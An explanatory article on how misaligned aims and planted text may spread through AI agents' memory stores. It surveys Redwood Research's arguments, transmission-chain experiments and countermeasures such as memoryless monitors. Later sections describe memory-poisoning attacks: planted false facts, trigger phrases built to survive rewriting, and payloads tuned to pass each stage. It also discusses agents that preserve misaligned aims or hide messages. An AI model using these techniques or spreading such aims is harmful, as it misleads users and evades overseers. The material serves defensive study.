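The spread could be gradual or sudden, according to Redwood Research. Both make a rare disposition more common or more potent, but only gradual spread requires evolution and so has to meet all four conditions from the previous section.

Text can spread suddenly in a single step, for example if one session adds a line to an instruction file that every agent in a company loads. This would be broadcasting, which could do just as much harm, but evidence of it wouldn't show that selection accumulates.

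Agents might also spread an aim without intending to. Redwood Research thinks developers may catch much of this when they routinely fix memory that causes visibly bad behaviour. Deliberate spread is harder to stop because the agent would try to get around the safeguards.

### What an audit before deployment can miss

Developers test a model before release partly to find out whether it pursues hidden aims, but a test can miss such an aim simply because it rarely appears. Suppose a model takes up a misaligned aim and writes a note about it in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. An audit of 5,000 sessions has about a 61% chance of finding no case, while a deployment of a million sessions should produce about 100.

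Redwood Research points out that an auditor who knows of the problem can't solve it just by filling a test memory with as many notes as the deployed model will have. By the time the deployed model has that many notes, they have a long history in which each influenced what later sessions wrote and kept. Notes that an auditor invents, or collects over a few days, haven't gone through the cumulative selection that determined which of the real notes lasted.

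This objection applies mainly to gradual spread. An auditor can test for sudden spread by placing one hostile note in a file and starting a new session.

### Whether selection in deployment is strong enough

In 2025, Redwood Research called the risk speculative. The author knew of no clear example and had no clear idea which medium the values would spread through, whether a memory store, shared files or further training during deployment.

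By May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* had taken a stronger position. It describes spread during deployment as the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developer, though still quite unlikely with the models of that time. It cites one case, a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X. The suspected channel was the internet, so the case is weak evidence about memory stores. It also involved a repeated persona rather than a plan to influence later sessions.

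Redwood Research found only one company report on a particular model that discussed such spread, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic saw no reason to expect that misbehaviour confined to certain contexts would be coherent, strategic or covert, and judged the overall risk very low, though higher than for earlier models. Redwood Research largely accepted the reasoning that the model couldn't spread misalignment unnoticed because it wasn't good enough at long, stealthy plans, but expected this limitation to disappear soon.

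A reader of the 2025 post had raised a different objection, arguing that selection among text memories should be less intense and more benign than reinforcement learning, the part of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reader added that the two processes act on similar material, so if training hasn't produced power-seeking aims in a model, they are unlikely to arise from its notes. The reader instead expected notes to spread faults already familiar from training, such as sloppy work or cheating on tests, but conceded that this reasoning is weaker if developers fight scheming hard in training and not at all in deployment.

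Selection for notes that help in the long term is also slow. If reviewers keep or discard notes according to how well six-month projects turn out, there are only two rounds of selection a year, compared with 365 if they judge the notes daily. Notes that help quickly can be copied many times before a note with long-term benefits has shown any advantage.

The author replied that work in deployment continues after the session ends, so an agent on a long project has more reason to think about what later sessions will do than a model in a training exercise does. The aim that persists also doesn't have to be the one that could spread best. The first aim to spread through memory might be dangerous, and it might persist because the sessions that hold it try to preserve it.

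The reader accepted that long-term thinking comes more naturally in deployment but doubted that text alone would turn a current model into a schemer, even if someone deliberately searched for such text. Neither side had data. For plain-text memory, though, the doubt concerns the weakest part of the argument, which is the share of models that adopt the aim after reading the text.

### People who prune memory as breeders

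Developers and users also decide which notes survive. A user who deletes bad entries and copies a good instruction file into the next project selects text as a breeder selects animals. In April 2025 Herd wrote that agents' creators still closely guided what the agents learned. A commenter on Herd's post described looser control in ChatGPT, where the user can edit, clear or switch off the memory but the model makes most of the edits.

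Redwood Research argues that when developers keep training a model on human feedback during deployment, the model by default has no intended way to pass knowledge to later versions of itself, because people decide how strongly to reinforce each behaviour.

Breeding normally favours notes that people find useful, but it works only on differences that people notice. If users delete half of the notes with an $m$ of 1.2 before any session reads them, $m$ falls to 0.6 and the lineage dies out. If less obvious wording means that users delete only a tenth, $m$ is 1.08 and the lineage can grow. Careless pruning may therefore favour notes that are harder to spot. Harmful text can also survive because the file containing it is useful as a whole.

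How much people prune stored text depends on the product. A programmer may read every change to a shared instruction file, but few users are likely to check hundreds of automatically saved notes.

### Countermeasures

Redwood Research proposes several countermeasures, and each interferes with selection at a different point.

| Countermeasure | Condition it removes or weakens | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
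| Several separate memory banks | Reproduction across the whole population: a note can't leave copies outside its own bank | Agents lose useful shared knowledge |
| Periodic deletion of memory | Accumulation: the chain of copies ends before many changes can build up | Good notes go too |
| Memory in readable text | The reproductive advantage of harmful notes: people can find and delete them | Developers may find other formats more effective, and a model may hide messages in ordinary text |
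| A monitor without the shared memory | Inheritance by the overseer: the notes can't change the monitor's own disposition | It may miss bad actions for lack of context, and it costs more to run |

Even infrequent deletion can limit how far a note spreads. If each note leads to 1.5 new ones, a line of notes grows about 58-fold in ten generations but only about 3.4-fold in three. But a reset helps only if it covers every carrier, because a copy left in a shared repository could start the line again.

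The monitor is a second copy of the model that checks the first one's actions. It can report the effects of notes even after the working agents have come to endorse them, though it doesn't stop the notes from spreading. Asking those agents to inspect their own memory is less reliable because they may already endorse what they find there. Redwood Research also suggests tracking how often sessions refer to each item, which would give a rough measure of how well it spreads.

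Redwood Research expects that repeated audits during deployment, a monitor without memory and the model's own help could remove much of the risk with little loss of performance. The developer has a lasting advantage because it can almost always return the model to its initial state.

### A simulation of messages and their hosts

In *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures*, Guttenberg and Rosa (2021) used a simulation to test whether copied messages would emerge without anyone designing them. They placed 1,024 small neural networks on a grid. Each message had 30 binary values, which allows about a billion different messages.

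At every step, each network received messages from its 24 nearest neighbours and stored up to 100 of them. It scored the stored messages, picked one according to the scores, and produced its own message from that one and its internal state. The design biased the networks towards repeating the messages they picked.

Each network also had a 10% chance per step of promoting a neighbour, and was more likely to promote one whose messages it had often picked. The software then copied the promoted network, with occasional mutations, over another nearby network. A network therefore left more offspring if others often picked its messages.

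Guttenberg and Rosa then removed parts of the system in separate runs of 10,000 steps:

| Condition | Most copies of one message at any time | Different messages that passed 40 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, three runs | 446 to 496 | 16 to 43 |
| Random promotion, different starting networks, two runs | 81 and 21 | 1 and 0 |
| Random promotion, identical starting networks | 12 | 0 |
| Promotion by attention, but no mutation | 25 | 0 |
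| Different networks that never changed | 6 | 0 |
| Identical networks that never changed | 153 | 9 |

The networks chose among messages in every condition. With random promotion, those choices no longer affected which networks reproduced, and common messages almost disappeared. In the full system, the networks evolved into better hosts for messages. A separate run of 300,000 steps kept producing new common messages, and some old ones lasted for about 50,000 steps.

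The exception is the control with identical, unchanging networks, where nine messages became common without any selection among networks, though the variety soon stopped growing. This control is the closest to present agents, many of which run on the same fixed model. Its common messages may also have been attractors, and counting identical messages can't rule that out.

The simulated networks also differ greatly from language-model agents in other ways. A language model can already repeat text before it reads its first note, and reading a note doesn't change its parameters. Most conditions in the simulation had only one run. When Guttenberg and Rosa also gave the networks a walking task, the messages neither helped nor hindered it, but the networks had no way to report on the task in their messages. The simulation supports the limited claim that message copying can evolve when attention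 to a message helps its sender reproduce. It provides no estimate of how receptive a language model would be to a note.

### Proposals to test models for what they spread

A 2026 proposal is to measure this in language models before release. Testers would build realistic groups of agents, such as a simulated company or a team of programmers, and have one or more of them introduce a phrase, a political position or some other idea during normal work. The testers would then observe how far it spread. If false or antisocial ideas spread, that would count against releasing the model. Some experiments on persuasive text already come close to this design.

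*Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* (2026), by a research fellow working with staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a related test of what a model does with misbehaviour it inherits. Testers would place the model in a context that already contains misaligned reasoning or actions and record whether it continues, corrects or ignores them. Earlier tests of this type presented the material as the model's own previous work. The proposed tests would also place it in memory files, shared repositories, messages and web pages. According to the post, preliminary results suggest that leading models sometimes continue the misbehaviour.

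Such a test could give a first estimate of $a$, the share of readers that adopts an aim. The notes would have to be realistic, because a model may recognise planted text and behave differently. To estimate $m$, testers would also have to let the model write its own notes and give those notes to new sessions. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* lists two experiments of this kind as future work, one counting how many successive summaries a misaligned aim survives and the other testing whether a model can take on the goal of passing the aim to another model.

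## Experiments on how faithfully models pass text on

Counting how many successive summaries an aim survives means sending a text through many hops and measuring it at each one. Psychologists have used such a method on people since Frederic Bartlett introduced it in 1932. In a transmission chain, the first participant receives a text and produces a version of it, and each later participant receives only the previous participant's version, as in the children's game of telephone. When the participants are language models, each can be a fresh session with the same instruction:

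$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{LLM}(\text{task}, x_i)$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting text, usually written by a human, and $x_i$ is the version after $i$ hops. Each text in the chain produces exactly one new version, however good or bad it is, so the design measures inheritance without selection. It can't show whether agents would copy one version more often than another.

### Attractors in the telephone game

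Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 hops on six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. They used 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. They ran each combination of model, text and instruction five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

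Software scored every version on four traits: toxicity (how likely the text is to be rude or disrespectful), positivity of tone, reading difficulty, and length in characters. A text could keep the same four scores even if every statement in it changed, because none of them measures factual content.

To look for attractors, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a trait's final value from its initial value:

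$$x_{50} = I + s\,x_0$$

The attractor is $I/(1-s)$, the value that another 50 hops would leave unchanged, and its strength is $1-s$. In an invented example where $I$ is 300 characters and $s$ is 0.25, the attractor is 400 characters. After 50 hops, a text of 1,000 characters has shrunk to 550 and a text of 200 has grown to 350. Another 50 hops bring them closer to the attractor, to about 438 and 388.

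The slope $s$ is the same kind of slope that measures heritability, but taken over 50 generations instead of one. A strong attractor here means that little of the difference between the starting texts is left at the end, though the loss at each hop can be small. If every hop had the same slope, a slope of 0.5 after 50 hops would correspond to about 0.986 per hop, which is close to perfect inheritance between parent and offspring.

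Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and trait. That is a weak finding by itself, since any slope between −1 and 1 produces one, but the attractors differed in strength. Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero and had stronger attractors than the other three traits. Looser instructions also produced stronger attractors. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. When models rephrased texts, the spread of positivity among the texts changed little from the start.

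The direction of drift depended on the model. On average, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 shortened texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. With both Llama 3 models, positivity clustered around two values. A straight line fits this pattern poorly. The pattern resembles the case in which Henrich and Boyd expected selection to work despite attractors, because there are two stable forms to select between. For selection to work here, the starting text would also have to influence which form a chain reaches, and the overall distribution can't show whether it does.

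The result of a single hop can poorly predict the result of a long chain. When the models took inspiration from each text, Mistral's versions were less toxic than the smaller Llama 3's after one hop but much more toxic after nine.

### Facts under repeated translation

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of facts as models translated short English documents into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 documents from each of three collections, and the main models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). After each round, a scoring method split the English version into single claims, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked them against the original.

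Factual accuracy declined for every language, though much more slowly for French, German and Dutch than for Thai. On news articles, the average gradient of the score per round was −0.004 for French and −0.018 for Thai with Llama, and −0.007 for French and −0.038 for Thai with Mistral. These figures are more useful for ranking languages than for predicting how much accuracy remains, since a constant loss of 0.038 per round would take a perfect score to zero within 27 rounds.

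One news item, translated repeatedly through Thai, originally reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000 after a large rock came loose from it. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving compensation and there had been an explosion. By the hundredth, a small car received the $50,000 after colliding with a large rock, again with an explosion.

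The number 50,000 lasted through the whole chain, although its currency and meaning changed. The original had no rock or explosion, but later versions still contained them dozens of rounds after these errors first appeared. Hintze's misspelled comment persisted in the same way in a controlled experiment. The lorry story is a single example that the researchers picked as an illustration, but it shows how a chain can lose its original content and still pass on content added along the way.

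Mixing models had no consistent effect. Chains that alternated at random between Llama and Mistral distorted texts more than either model did alone when translating through French. When translating through Thai, the mixed chains distorted texts less than Mistral but more than Llama. Distortion fell when Mohamed and colleagues used more restrictive prompts or controlled the temperature, a setting for how random the choice of each word is.

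### The instruction to be accurate

Models in such experiments pass text on faithfully partly because they are instructed to. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of simulations in which language models stand in for human groups, replicates a different telephone experiment, with 15 agents in a row. The original prompt included an instruction to convey the message "as accurately as possible". Without this instruction, the messages moved away from the original meaning significantly faster.

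A further version told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The audit found no statistically significant difference between these chains and the ones without an instruction ($p = 0.079$), and it attributes the earlier fidelity to the prompt. The evidence from removing the accuracy instruction is sound, but the comparison with deliberate inaccuracy is weak. The estimated coefficient for deliberate inaccuracy was 0.044, larger than the 0.011 for removing the accuracy instruction but much less certain. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether agents without an instruction distort a message as badly as agents told to be inaccurate.

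The version without the accuracy instruction is probably closer to how agent memory works. Memory software typically prompts a model to keep what will be useful later, which leaves the model free to drop or reword the rest. Agents also store real notes and combine them with information they already hold. *The PIMMUR Principles* criticizes telephone games because their agents rephrase a message without doing either.

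### What rewriting does to an agent's notes

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a failure called context collapse, which appeared in a case study on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. A model had to rewrite its whole accumulated context at each step. As the context grew, the model tended to compress it into a much shorter, less informative summary, and performance dropped sharply.

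A collapse differs from the gradual loss in a telephone game. When loss is gradual, a file of 200 lessons, each with a 99% chance of surviving a rewrite, loses about two each time. In a collapse, a single rewrite can remove most of the lessons, including ones that had survived many earlier rewrites. One case study can't establish how often this happens, but it suggests that the fidelity of a typical rewrite may be a poor guide to the fidelity of the worst one.

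The paper also describes a "brevity bias", in which repeated optimisation tends to turn prompts into short, generic ones without the details that distinguished the longer texts they came from.

Software can erase those differences without paraphrasing anything. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that keeps a population of programs, has worker agents write variants of them, and revises its own methods. On a task that involved planning a cleaning route, it gave new workers a digest made from the first line of each earlier report. Every report opened with the same preamble about verification, so the workers could not learn from the digest what others had tried. The agent eventually noticed and switched to using the line that described the change.

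The faulty digest is an extreme case of fidelity without heredity because it copied its lines perfectly but passed on none of the differences between the reports.

Ahmed and colleagues report another case, in which the agent tried to pack 26 circles into a square. Workers inherited exact copies of the programs in its memory, but the best program's result depended on elapsed time, so running it again gave a slightly different arrangement. The agent then began storing the arrangement itself, as the centres and radii of the circles, and passing these numbers to every worker. After this change, a stretch of 17 attempts with almost no progress ended.

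### Notes handed from agent to agent

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The agent has to work out that two lamps show the right dial settings, one button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it under certain conditions. Each attempt, which Liu calls a life, earns 0 to 5 marks. The rules of every world fit into 300 characters, and models given the rules in this form averaged at least 4.6 marks.

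In the main chain, eight agents played one life each. Each inherited only a note of up to 300 characters, and used that note and its own life to write the next one. For comparison, a single agent played all eight lives and kept its whole history. Over the last four lives, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.12 marks in the chain and 4.57 as a single agent, and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 3.77 and 4.41. The other four models also did worse in the chain. For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain performed about as well as the single agent after four lives.

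Liu then varied what the players and the writers of the notes could see. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where it had lost most:

| What the next player receives | What the writer of the note sees | Average marks, lives 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The previous note and the records of all lives so far | 3.47 |
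| The full record of earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own full history, as a single agent | No note | 4.24 |

On the ten worst worlds, letting the writer consult the full record more than doubled the score at the same length limit, so most of the damage came from summarising summaries. Choosing the worst worlds exaggerates the usual effect. Across all 56, access to the record raised the score from 3.77 to 4.16. Better instructions were much less effective than access to the record. On the ten worlds, asking the writer for a ledger of confirmed, excluded and open points gave 1.57 marks, and asking for a revision of the inherited note gave 1.98. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters helped far more, giving 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for observations nobody can explain yet.

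According to Liu, a rule that takes several lives to work out starts as scattered observations. An agent that doesn't know an observation matters leaves it out of what it writes, so the next agent can't combine it with its own observations. Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size would occur in software engineering or other real work.

### How much a note takes from its parent

Liu also had another model check every note for each rule of its world, which allows heredity to be estimated for single facts. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note did so 89% of the time. When a fact was absent from a note, it appeared in the next one 14% of the time. For a trait that is either present or absent, the slope of offspring on parent is the difference between these two rates, here about 0.75. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates are 87% and 15%, a difference of 0.72.

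These slopes are probably too high as measures of the parent's influence. Some rules are easy to discover, so they appear in both parent and offspring even without copying.

Rediscovery also keeps the notes from decaying. The share of rules recorded correctly in GPT-6.1 Sol's notes rose from 30% after the first life to 50% by the fifth and then levelled off, because each player could learn some of the missing rules from the world. If 11% of correct facts vanished at every hop and nothing replaced them, the eighth note would contain only about 44% of the correct facts in the first.

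Repeated false statements are better evidence of inheritance than repeated true ones, because players are less likely to arrive at them independently. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes repeated a false statement from the previous note 60% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's did so 49% of the time, although false statements made up only 6% and 4% of the facts in late notes. Some repetition could still come from two players misreading the same evidence in the same way.

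Writing each summary from the full record makes notes more accurate and should make them depend less on earlier summaries. If one summary introduces an error, each later writer can check it against the original evidence. But if the error is in the record itself, every new writer will encounter it again.

### Following a retrieved example

Agents can also inherit behaviour from a stored record without repeating its words. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) uses the term "experience-following" for an agent's tendency to reproduce the behaviour shown in a record it retrieves from an earlier task. If the software then stores the new attempt, the memory holds a second record of the same behaviour.

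Yang and colleagues keep retrieved entries out of new records, but this doesn't stop the loop, because the agent puts the old entry's content into its own actions, which the new record includes.

The study identifies two resulting problems. In error propagation, an agent imitates a faulty record and stores the fault again. In misaligned experience replay, it repeats an experience that doesn't suit the current task. The study proposes adding records to memory selectively and deleting some later. With three agents on three different tasks, this improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over simpler policies.

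In evolutionary terms, filtering new records selects among offspring before they can reproduce, and deleting old records culls older members of the population. Both can act on heritable traits only because agents follow the records they retrieve.

### File copying, quotation and paraphrase

Text can pass from one place to another in three ways, which differ in how small a change in the parent they pass on.

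| Mode of transmission | Typical case | Would a small change in the parent show in the offspring? |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-for-byte copying | Git downloads an instruction file | Yes, down to a misspelling or an extra space |
| Quotation by a model | An agent types a rule from one file into another | Usually, though the model may correct a misspelling or tidy the punctuation |
| Paraphrase | A model summarises a session or merges notes | Only if the change affects meaning and the model keeps that part |

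Byte-for-byte copying produces no new variants and has a slope of 1 for every trait, at least until somebody edits the copy. Organon's workers sometimes returned a program identical to its parent. In the cleaning-route task, the agent treated an unchanged file as a fault to repair.

Quotation has the least evidence, since the chains described above all had models rewrite, translate or summarise. Exact copies should become much less likely as the text gets longer. If a model reproduced each token correctly with probability 0.9999, it would copy a 1,000-token passage exactly about 90% of the time, and the passage would survive ten hops unchanged about 37% of the time. Errors would also follow a pattern, because a model is more likely to turn an odd spelling into a normal one than the reverse. An agent can avoid these errors by running a copy command instead of retyping the text, and an attacker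 can try to prevent paraphrase by including an instruction in the payload to copy it verbatim.

Whether a trait survives paraphrase depends on the trait. A changed comma will normally vanish at the first hop. If someone changes "30 seconds" to "40 seconds" in a rule, the new number may well last several hops, as the sum of money did in the lorry story. A rude tone will probably fade, as toxicity did in the chains of Perez and colleagues.

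In one Organon task, workers tried to combine programs using only written reports of how the other programs worked. After two such attempts brought no clear gain or loss, the agent switched to passing on the full source code instead. Two attempts are far too few to show that relying on reports prevented a clear gain.

### Likeness without heredity

When models paraphrase, their outputs can grow more alike even as they inherit less. This is clearest for toxicity, which after many hops was near zero in almost every text, whichever chain the text belonged to, as Sperber's objection predicts. If we measured only the similarity between neighbouring versions, we would wrongly conclude that the chains copied toxicity very well.

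Agents can also converge without passing text to one another. In Organon's cleaning-route task, four of eight workers running at the same time made the same change to their programs, though none could see the others' work. If the workers had run one after another, the last three of those four might have looked like they had copied the first. It is also hard to tell whether similar posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were copied or written independently.

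To distinguish inheritance from mere similarity, an experiment needs parent notes that differ in a detail where the model has no reason to prefer one version. Suppose 100 sessions read a note that says to wait 20 seconds before retrying a failed download, another 100 read the same note with 30 seconds, and each session then writes a new note. If 90 of the new notes in the first group say 20 and 85 in the second say 30, the number is strongly heritable. If nearly all 200 say to "wait briefly", they will be more alike than in the first case, but the difference between their parents will be lost.

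## Experiments that poison one agent's memory

Attack experiments come close to the test just described, because attackers plant text that an agent would have no reason to write by itself. The planted text, or payload, might be a false claim that an attacker's server is the official download site for a program. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their test agents with and without such payloads. The agents did what the attacker intended in 0.35% of cases without a payload and 73.4% with one, so the planted text almost certainly caused the behaviour.

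### Written, retrieved and used

Like any stored text, a payload affects a later session only if it passes three stages: the memory system writes it down, a later request retrieves it, and the model acts on it. If each rate counts only the cases that passed the stage before, the overall rate is the product:

$$P = p_{\text{write}} \times p_{\text{retrieve}} \times p_{\text{use}}$$

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured all three rates for six models. Their attacker controls a single document, such as a web page or a piece of code, and cannot see the memory store or take part in later sessions. The document contains text designed to make the assistant save a false fact about its user. To find a wording that worked with many documents and false facts, the researchers had one language model propose versions while a second diagnosed the failures.

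The researchers tested 700 combinations of a document and a false fact. In 500 of them, the false fact was about the user's preferences, beliefs or persona, and in the other 200 it was about actions, such as where to upload exported files. For the later stages, they put 400 of the false facts into memory stores that also held harmless memories, then started new sessions without the document. Half of the requests in these sessions were related to the false memory. The sessions about actions ran in a simulated OpenClaw environment.

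The table gives the rates for false preferences when the model decides what to save and the later request is related. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Model | Written | Retrieved | Used | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 66% |
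| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% | 78% |

GPT-5.4 saved nearly every false preference, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved fewer than two thirds. But Claude relied more often on what it had saved, so multiplying the rate of saving by the rate of use gives almost the same result for both models. A high rate of false memories therefore doesn't by itself make an assistant easy to control.

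Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated overall rates with the three stages coupled. For false preferences, these ranged from 41.0% to 73.9%, close to the products of the stage averages. For actions, they ranged from 3.0% to 66.0%, whereas multiplying the averages for GPT-5.4 would give 79%. Multiplying averages gives the exact overall rate only if success at one stage is unrelated to success at the next. The result is too high if, for example, the false facts that are easiest to plant are also the least likely to change what an agent does.

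False facts about actions were harder to plant, though GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of them, compared with 6.5% for Claude. But once the software retrieved one for a related request, the six models acted on it in 60% (Claude) to 89% of cases.

Unrelated requests were much safer. They retrieved false preferences 3% to 8% of the time and false facts about actions 13% to 18% of the time, and the coupled overall rate never exceeded 5%.

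The software around the model also affects the first stage. When a separate program wrote the memories, the rate at which false preferences were saved fell from 99.8% to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% for Claude. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false facts when Pulipaka and colleagues presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude or Gemini.

They then tried some of the successful attacks by hand on the public web versions of the assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. This confirms that the attacks work on real products, but all of them had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often a new attack would succeed.

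### From database access to ordinary queries

AgentPoison, the first well-known attack on agent memory, was published in 2024 and assumed that the attacker could write entries directly into the database. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *MemPoison* that attackers usually have access only to the chat interface.

In MINJA, an attack published in 2025, a regular user poisons an agent's memory, which serves many users, through ordinary queries alone. The attacker adds an instruction with plausible reasoning to a query, for example that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number. The attacker then repeats the query with shorter and shorter versions of the instruction, until the agent has stored what looks like a record of normal work. When another user asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve this record and look up the wrong person. The MINJA paper reported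 that over 95% of injections succeeded, and that over 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) suspected that these rates depended on the memory being nearly empty. They repeated the attack on an agent for health records, using 50 variants of the instruction. The memory started empty in one condition and held six legitimate records in the other, two of them about the targeted patient.

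| Model | Injection success, empty memory | Attack success, empty memory | Injection success, six records | Attack success, six records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 62% | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 100% | 52.94% | 99.95% | 0% |

Six legitimate records were enough to stop nearly all the attacks, though apparently in a different way for each model. With GPT-4o-mini, the legitimate records displaced the poisoned ones in retrieval. Llama accepted the poisoned instructions almost every time but still used the right patient number. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues think it followed the pattern of the correct examples in its context. Increasing the number of attack queries from two to four made no significant difference.

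The study used only one pair of patients and one question. The agent also searched its memory by counting how many characters differ between two texts, which favours records that mention only the patient in the question over poisoned ones that mention two patients.

Legitimate entries gave less protection in the much fuller stores that Zang and colleagues used. These stores normally held 1,000 harmless entries, including some with the correct answers to the test questions. As the number of harmless entries rose from 100 to 3,000, searches returned the poisoned entries less often, but the attack still succeeded in 59% to 69% of cases at 3,000. Zang and colleagues had designed their payloads to compete in retrieval, so legitimate entries may protect a store much less against carefully worded payloads than against crude ones.

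### Getting past the writer

Many agents store nearly everything they process, so an attacker can easily get text into their memory. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, attacked personal assistants through email. In their example, a message falsely says that a colleague has a new address, and the assistant later sends the colleague's mail there. Across five agent designs and four models, about 98% of the payloads entered memory, and about 60% were later retrieved and influenced the agent's behaviour.

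Other systems extract a few facts from each session and rewrite them, so a payload can lose the part that makes it work. MemPoison is an attack on such systems. It plants a harmful claim that stays inactive until a request contains a particular trigger phrase, and it has to preserve both the claim and the phrase. Wang and colleagues combine three techniques:

- They join the phrase and the claim in a single coherent statement, so that the system doesn't discard the phrase or store the two separately.
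- They make the phrase resemble a name, because models tend to keep names unchanged when they rewrite a text.
- They choose a phrase that gives the texts containing it similar vectors. A request with the phrase then retrieves the entry, while ordinary requests don't.

The attack succeeded in up to 95% of cases. The second technique depends on some words being much more likely than others to survive a paraphrase, so it is direct evidence about copying. An attacker can choose such words, but the useful details in an ordinary note may be in a form that models tend to drop.

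Improving a payload for one stage can harm it at another. Zang and colleagues tested four earlier attacks on four memory systems. When they reworded the payloads to resemble likely future requests, the share that survived being written to memory fell from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory systems' processing also removed some of the words that helped retrieval. Searches found 93.1% of the payloads when the researchers stored them unchanged, but only 77.9% after the systems had processed them.

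Their own attack, PipePoison, considers the stages together. The attacker runs local copies of agent systems, finds the stage where a payload fails most often, revises the payload for that stage, and tests the result. They evaluated it on 300 tasks, using every combination of three agent frameworks and four memory systems. On average, the harmful content survived being written to memory in 76.1% of cases, a search returned an entry derived from the payload in 94.2%, and the agent did what the attacker intended in 73.4%. The last figure already covers all the stages, so it shouldn't be multiplied by the others. The best earlier attack reached 54.3%.

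Dividing 73.4% by 76.1% indicates that about 96% of the payloads that survived writing changed the agent's behaviour, so most of this attack's failures happened at the writing step.

PipePoison also worked on systems it had not been tuned on. Zang and colleagues tuned payloads on three configurations, then tried them on others with a different agent framework, memory system, language model and embedding model (the model that turns text into vectors). The attack succeeded in 58% to 64% of cases. Tuning to a stricter target raised success to 91% on a system identical to the attacker's own but lowered it to between 46% and 58% on different ones, because the payloads had become too specialised.

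A published success rate describes a payload in a particular set-up, and the same attack can give very different results in another laboratory. Zang and colleagues tested the methods of Pulipaka and colleagues and of Torres and colleagues for comparison. At the writing stage, these succeeded 40.6% and 41.8% of the time, compared with up to 99.8% and about 98% in the original experiments. Their overall success rates were 35.7% and 32.0%. Tuning may explain part of the gap, because researchers sometimes tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. The payload also arrived among three search results in these tests, so the memory system had other material to save. With ten results, PipePoison's own writing rate fell to between 52% and 61%.

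### Why eager agents are easier to poison

A payload has more chances to enter memory if an agent saves more of what it reads, and more chances to take effect if the agent consults its memory more often. Dash and colleagues compared two such agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B with default settings.

The cases cover the four occasions for writing to memory described earlier, including an explicit order to remember something and the automatic summary of a long session. In each case the agent processes a payload during a task, and a language model then checks the memory for the attacker's instruction. In a second session, the agent receives a related request, which shows whether the instruction affects it. The second rate in the table covers only cases in which the check found the instruction in memory.

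| Type of payload | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later influence | Hermes: written | Hermes: later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit order to remember | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Order that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim repeated so that the summary keeps it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
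| False record of an earlier success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Averaged over the two agents, 50.46% of the payloads entered memory, and 41.05% of those influenced the second session. But multiplying the two rates for each type of payload and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and about 43% on Hermes.

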